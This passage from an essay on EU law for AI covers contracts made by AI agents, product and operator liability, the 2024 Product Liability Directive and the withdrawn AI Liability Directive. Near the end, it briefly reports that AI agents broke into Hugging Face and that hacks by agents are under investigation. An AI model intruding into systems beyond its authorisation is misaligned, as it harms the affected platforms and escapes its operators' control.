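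Jonas can first demand a repair or a replacement, but the shop can't repair the software, and another lock of the same model would have the same flaw. If the shop finds no other solution within a reasonable time, he can end the contract and get his 200 euros back. The shop could prevent this only by proving that the problem is minor, which seems hopeless. Jonas could instead keep the lock and claim back part of the price. If a secure lock of this kind is worth 250 euros and the insecure one 100, the flaw reduces the lock's value by 60 per cent, so he gets back 60 per cent of what he paid, or 120 euros.

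Now suppose a burglar exploits the flaw and steals a bicycle worth 3,000 euros. The directive gives Jonas no claim for the bicycle. If he lives in a country that awards damages only for fault, the shop can reply that it didn't know about the flaw and couldn't fix it. Product liability law determines whether the manufacturer has to pay.

Jonas would also lose his contract claim if he had ignored an update that came with a clear warning, or if he had properly accepted when he bought the lock that it would get no security updates. If the researcher had found the flaw only in 2035, the result would depend on how long buyers may expect updates. Mechanical locks can last for decades, but it is uncertain whether a court would expect an app to last as long.

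### Contracts that AI systems make

Jonas chose his lock himself. If an AI agent had ordered it for him, the question in contract law would be who had agreed to what. The ninth Münster Colloquium dealt with this question in January 2025. A month earlier, the United Nations General Assembly had recommended that all states consider a new Model Law on Automated Contracting. UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's trade law commission, offers it as a template for national legislation, so it is not binding.

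Suppose a restaurant's AI agent orders 40 kilograms of rice a week from a wholesaler, and one Monday it orders 4,000. Under the model law, the order is not invalid merely because no human checked it. Unless the firms have agreed on another procedure, it counts as the restaurant's order, even if the result was unexpected, because the restaurant uses the system for that purpose. Under an optional article, however, the wholesaler cannot rely on the order if the restaurant could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the restaurant did not expect it. An order a hundred times the usual size probably meets both conditions, but one for 60 kilograms probably does not, so the restaurant would have to pay for it.

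Lawyers usually look for some intention behind a contract, but nobody at the restaurant intended to buy four tonnes of rice. The University of Münster's programme opened with a paper by Henry Gabriel of Elon University on what an intention to contract means when AI is involved. In his chapter, Gabriel considers AI as a legal person, as the user's agent and as a tool. If the system is a tool, the order is the restaurant's, much as if an employee had mistyped it. If it is an agent, a court might ask whether it exceeded its authority. Sebastian Schwamberger of the University of Rostock examines whether the developer, the provider or the operator becomes the party to the contract.

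The optional article depends on what the wholesaler knew, which is harder to establish if the wholesaler also uses AI and no employee saw the order. A court could attribute to the wholesaler everything its system recorded, or only what an attentive employee would have noticed. Georg Borges spoke about knowledge in AI systems, and Christian Twigg-Flesner of the University of Warwick spoke about how to attribute knowledge and about the information traders must provide before a contract. The problem with this information affects consumers directly, since a trader may give it to a shopping agent whose owner never reads it.

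Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna spoke about unexpected outcomes. Participants also discussed her draft "Principles for AI in Contracting", which separate three steps: identifying the operator, attributing the AI agent to that operator and attributing the particular output. In the rice case, the first two steps are easy and the dispute is about the third. The University of Vienna's *Christiane Wendehorst as a speaker at the 9th Münster Colloquium* (2025) reports that institutions such as UNCITRAL drew significantly on her work.

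The resulting University of Münster volume, *AI-Contracting*, contains most of the papers, but not Borges's. Schulze has no chapter of his own in it. The three editors jointly wrote the introduction, which covers the parties, attribution and the validity of contracts.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, reported seven months after the colloquium that the Commission was considering bringing the UN model law into EU law, alongside non-binding tools such as recommendations and voluntary contract terms. The Commission's current plans are for non-binding tools. According to its *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*, an expert group that started in July 2026 is to help it develop model contract terms and guidance on choosing AI contracting systems.

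Two of the Münster speakers, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), are working on something similar for business contracts. Their May draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, did not yet have the institute's approval. Such terms can help the restaurant and the wholesaler if they agree on them in advance. For consumers, the institute adopted model rules on digital assistants in 2025, but a shopper whose agent buys the wrong lock can't rely on them unless a legislator enacts them or the trader accepts them.

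## How far EU liability legislation matches the editors' views

Since 2019 the EU has updated its rules on producers' liability much as the editors hoped, but it has made none on operators' liability, though it came close. The Commission's expert group reported in November 2019, and the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) then set out a complete draft law on operators. Members passed this resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary.

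The Commission did not take up the draft. On 28 September 2022 it proposed a new directive on product liability and, separately, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault. The product liability proposal became the 2024 Product Liability Directive, but the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in October 2025.

| Point in the 2019 introduction | What EU bodies proposed | EU law in December 2026 |
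|---|---|---|
| Rules at EU level | A regulation on operators (Parliament), two directives (Commission) | A directive on producers only |
| Software as a product | Yes (expert group, Commission) | Yes |
| Strict operator liability | Yes, for riskier systems (expert group, Parliament) | None |
| Easier proof | For claims over defects and claims over fault | For claims over defects only |
| Insurance | Compulsory for high-risk AI (Parliament) | No new duty |
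| Layers that differ by sector | A list of high-risk systems and critical sectors (Parliament) | The same rules for nearly all products, alongside national law |

### Software and systems that learn

The European Union's new *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) answers the editors' question about faulty code by including software in its definition of products (Article 4). The main exception is free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially. DataGuidance (2024), in *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*, notes that a recital also counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

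Data is a harder case. Data as such is not on the list of products, but a digital service counts as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. A manufacturer that builds an online weather service into a pump may therefore be liable for the forecasts. *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*, by Koch, Borghetti and colleagues, had advised against covering regular supplies of data such as maps, partly because the people who use them usually have a contract with the supplier. A neighbour harmed by faulty data, however, would have no contract to rely on.

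The directive deals more fully with learning. Article 7 requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when they decide whether it is defective. Article 11 still lets a manufacturer escape liability for a defect that probably arose after the product went on the market, unless the defect was caused by software, or a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can send updates has that control, so it may be liable for a product that was safe when sold but became dangerous later.

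This also helps with a gap the editors found in sales law, where the seller must provide updates but often can't write them. The manufacturer now has a financial reason to write them. But the directive gives the buyer a claim only after the product has caused damage, so she still can't use it to demand an update from the manufacturer.

The EU rejected its experts' advice on one point. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) recommended that producers lose the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The directive keeps this defence and extends it to the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. This defence could be the manufacturer's best argument when a system learns something nobody foresaw.

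### Who counts as the operator

The expert group agreed with the editors that some operators should be strictly liable, but it distinguished two kinds. If a shop sends out delivery robots, it is the "frontend" operator, because it decides when and where to use them. The company that keeps changing the robots' navigation software and runs the servers that support it is the "backend" operator. The group would impose strict liability on whichever operator has more control over the risk.

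This partly matches Wagner's view that manufacturers should be liable, since the backend operator will often be the manufacturer. The editors' introduction does not make the distinction. The distinction improves on their argument because it shifts the question from who switched the machine on to who can make it safer.

Parliament's draft used the same two kinds of operator but made them jointly liable, so that a victim could claim the whole sum from either. It also settled which defences operators of high-risk systems could raise, which the editors had left open. The only defence would be *force majeure*, an overwhelming outside event. An operator could not escape liability by showing that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously.

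In return, the draft capped compensation per accident, not per victim, at 2 million euros for death and injury and 1 million for damage to property. Suppose a high-risk robot injures three people whose losses are 1.5 million, 1 million and 500,000 euros. Their losses total 3 million, so each would receive two thirds of their loss, or 1 million, about 667,000 and about 333,000 euros respectively.

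Operators of all other AI systems would have been liable unless they proved that they were not at fault. They could do this by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed every update. Anna, the owner of the garden pump, could probably have shown this. The draft was thus stricter than the editors' suggestions for a few systems and more lenient for the rest.

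Zech (2022) observes in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability* that the proposal did not conclusively settle manufacturers' responsibility. A backend operator that was also the producer would normally fall under product liability law, but the new regulation would take precedence if the producer was the only operator.

The Commission's 2022 proposals contained no strict liability for operators. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called them half-hearted and proposed a distinction between high-risk systems that the editors' introduction lacks. He would impose truly strict liability for systems that should not harm anyone, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. Other systems, such as credit scoring, inevitably disadvantage the people they reject. Nobody could offer these services if every rejection led to strict liability, so Hacker would only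 make it easier for those people to prove their case. He would generally hold consumers liable only for fault.

Andrea Bertolini, a private-law scholar, returned to strict liability in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee. Bertolini favours making a single operator strictly liable for each high-risk system. The victim would then have one obvious person to claim from, and the operator could recover the money from other firms in the supply chain. Bertolini argues that this would make rules on disclosure and presumptions largely unnecessary, because the victim would no longer have to prove a defect or fault. It would also leave the firms, rather than the victim, to dispute who caused the accident, though a small operator might not win that dispute against a large software company.

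### Easier proof, but only against producers

The editors had left open who should bear the burden of proof. The 2024 directive keeps it on the claimant, but Articles 9 and 10 make it easier to meet.

If the injured person presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned, as when a battery catches fire in normal use. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such damage is typical of that defect.

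The last presumption matters most for AI. If the claimant faces excessive difficulties despite the disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

If Anna's pump had gone on sale after 8 December 2026 and then flooded Ben's house, Ben could use the last presumption. If the manufacturer still controlled the software, it could not defend itself by arguing that the pump had learned the behaviour after the sale. Ben could recover all 20,000 euros, since the directive has no 500-euro deduction. He would still have no new claim against Anna, and he could still lose if the manufacturer proved that nobody could have discovered the defect.

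The expert group recommended that producers be required to build logging into their products where appropriate, and that missing logs count against them. Article 9 of the directive is narrower and covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a manufacturer whose product recorded nothing may have little to disclose. It is not obvious that a court could hold this against the manufacturer.

The AI Liability Directive proposal would have helped claimants bringing fault-based claims, including those against operators. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and a presumption would have helped victims prove causation. The benefit would have been modest because victims would generally still have had to prove that the defendant was at fault.

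The withdrawal probably matters most to people whose losses the 2024 directive doesn't cover. That directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. A woman rejected by a recruitment system because of her sex has no injury or damaged property, so she has to rely on national law and the rules against discrimination. Koch and colleagues had pointed out that the debate about liability usually ignored such cases, and the editors' introduction, whose examples are pumps and cars, also leaves them out.

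### Insurance and sectors

The editors wanted insurance to accompany strict liability, but the expert group was cautious about making it compulsory. If insurers know too little about a new technology to offer cover, a duty to insure in effect bans the technology. The experts thought a cap on liability could partly solve this problem, and they considered compulsory insurance most suitable for transport and industries with a high potential for injury. They also suggested compensation funds for victims of uninsured or unidentified machines.

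Parliament wanted compulsory insurance for all high-risk systems and rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme. In a chapter for the seventh Münster volume, Helmut Heiss of the University of Zurich describes how the Commission put the question of insurance off in one of its 2022 proposals and avoided it in the other. The 2024 directive does not require insurance. Article 15 also forbids caps on what a victim can recover under the directive, although caps make a risk easier to insure. But without strict liability for operators, the EU had less need for compulsory insurance.

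The editors' idea of a different mixture of rules for each sector is the one EU legislation has followed least. Parliament considered sector rules preferable in principle but thought a common framework necessary, and the 2024 directive applies the same rules to pumps, cars and medical software. The directive leaves national claims based on contract, fault and strict liability in place, so layers of liability do exist. But the editors thought the main task was to arrange and balance these layers, which nobody has done at EU level. Member states are doing some of this themselves, as Germany has with its law on automated driving.

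### European rules and the withdrawal

The EU has followed the editors' preference for European rules on producer liability, where the case for such rules was strongest. Article 3 of the 2024 directive requires full harmonisation, with some exceptions. For operator liability, Parliament asked for a regulation, which would have applied directly without national statutes. The Commission instead proposed a directive that would have set only minimum standards, and later withdrew it.

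On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it intended to withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement". It approved the withdrawal on 16 July (Council of the EU, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025), and the notice appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025).

The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have played a part, but that the proposal's prospects had not looked good before the summit. There is good evidence for this. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reported that members of Parliament's internal market committee were already arguing about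 the proposal two weeks before the announcement. In May the committee called it premature and unnecessary.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, also argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). This is a reasonable objection to a minimum standard that courts would have had to fit into 27 different laws on fault, but a poor argument for having no EU rules, because those different laws remain.

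Bertolini likewise expects the proposal's withdrawal to lead to more national rules that conflict with each other, but he considers the original proposal even worse, since it would have had the same drawbacks and made better legislation harder to pass later. If he is right, the withdrawal in October 2025 hurt the editors' cause less than the Commission's September 2022 proposal did by leaving out strict liability for operators.

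### The colloquium of 2022

The Münster Colloquium on the two proposals took place on 17 and 18 November 2022, seven weeks after the Commission published them. The University of Münster described it as the first expert event on the subject. Staudenmayer presented the Commission's initiatives, and Schulze gave the concluding remarks. Speakers discussed fault, operators, causation, proof and insurance. Representatives of the German justice ministry, the German insurers' association and the European consumer organisation BEUC sat on the panel.

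The papers appeared in *Liability for AI* (2023). In their introduction, the editors describe the proposals as opening a new chapter in adapting private law to digital change. They discuss the particular challenges of AI and then other options for legislation, under the headings "holistic", "targeted" and "coherent" approach. Which approach they prefer is not clear from these headings, so we cannot safely assume that they still held their 2019 view of operators.

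Christiane Wendehorst examines whether product liability or operator liability is the better approach. Besides strict liability, she considers vicarious liability, under which an operator is liable for its AI much as an employer is for its staff, and liability for failing to comply with rules. Georg Borges examines operators' duties to monitor their systems and whether the operator or the manufacturer should be strictly liable. BEUC's Frederico Oliveira da Silva calls the proposal on AI liability "an obstacle course for consumers" in his title.

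### Influence or agreement?

The membership of the expert group is the best evidence that the Münster Colloquia influenced EU policy. Four of the group's sixteen members, Borges, Ernst Karner, Bernhard Koch and Gerald Spindler, wrote chapters for the 2019 volume. Five members spoke at the 2022 colloquium: Borges, Koch, Spindler, Wendehorst and Eugenia Dacoronia. Wendehorst also sat on the committee that drafted the group's report, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI President Contributes to the Output of the European Commission’s Expert Group* (2019). None of the three editors belonged to the expert group.

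This shows that the experts had a chance to discuss their ideas in Münster, but not that the ideas came from there. They were established scholars of liability law whom the Commission might well have chosen anyway. The most distinctive idea in their report, the division of operators into two kinds, is not in the editors' introduction.

The similarities in the reasoning are also weak evidence of the editors' influence. Parliament's draft states that a person who creates or maintains a risk for the public is liable if it causes harm, which is very close to the editors' argument for operator liability. But Parliament rightly presents this as a widely accepted principle, since lawyers have defended strict liability on this ground for generations. Parliament had also asked for EU legislation on robots in February 2017, more than a year before the first colloquium on AI. Its 2020 resolution lists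 the expert group's report among its sources but no Münster volume, though this proves little because such lists mostly contain official documents.

Staudenmayer had the most direct connection with the Commission, but he could have passed ideas in either direction. When he came to Münster in 2022 to explain the Commission's proposals, they had already been published, so that colloquium could have affected only the later negotiations. Schulze also doesn't deserve credit for the European Law Institute's response to the Commission's consultation, which recommended treating software as a product. Seven scholars signed it, including Koch, Borghetti and Wendehorst, but he did not.

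The evidence indicates that Schulze helped run a forum where several of the people who shaped EU policy tested their ideas, but it is not enough to trace any article of the 2024 directive to him or to the editors. The EU also decided against strict liability for operators, the issue on which the editors had taken their firmest position.

### The position in December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the 2024 directive, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Missing the deadline would harm victims, who need a national statute to rely on. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so the old rules will govern many accidents for years.

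Full harmonisation leaves national parliaments few choices, but Germany can keep its special liability for medicines because the directive preserves special systems that existed on 30 July 1985. National law still determines how far victims receive compensation for non-material losses such as pain.

The argument about AI-specific rules has started again. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc 2026) describes a debate in Parliament on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right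 replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its 2024 law on the safety of AI systems.

Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Virkkunen shares Kokalari's view. But the centre-right is not united. Axel Voss, who drafted Parliament's 2020 resolution, is among the members who have recently spoken of gaps in the law.

The AI Act can't replace liability rules, because it regulates companies but gives an injured person no claim for compensation. It can help her indirectly, because the court presumes a defect under the 2024 directive if a manufacturer breaks a safety requirement in the Act that was meant to prevent her injury. But the EU has recently delayed a core part of the Act, and claimants can't rely on requirements that don't yet apply. They also can't use the presumption against an operator who is not the manufacturer.
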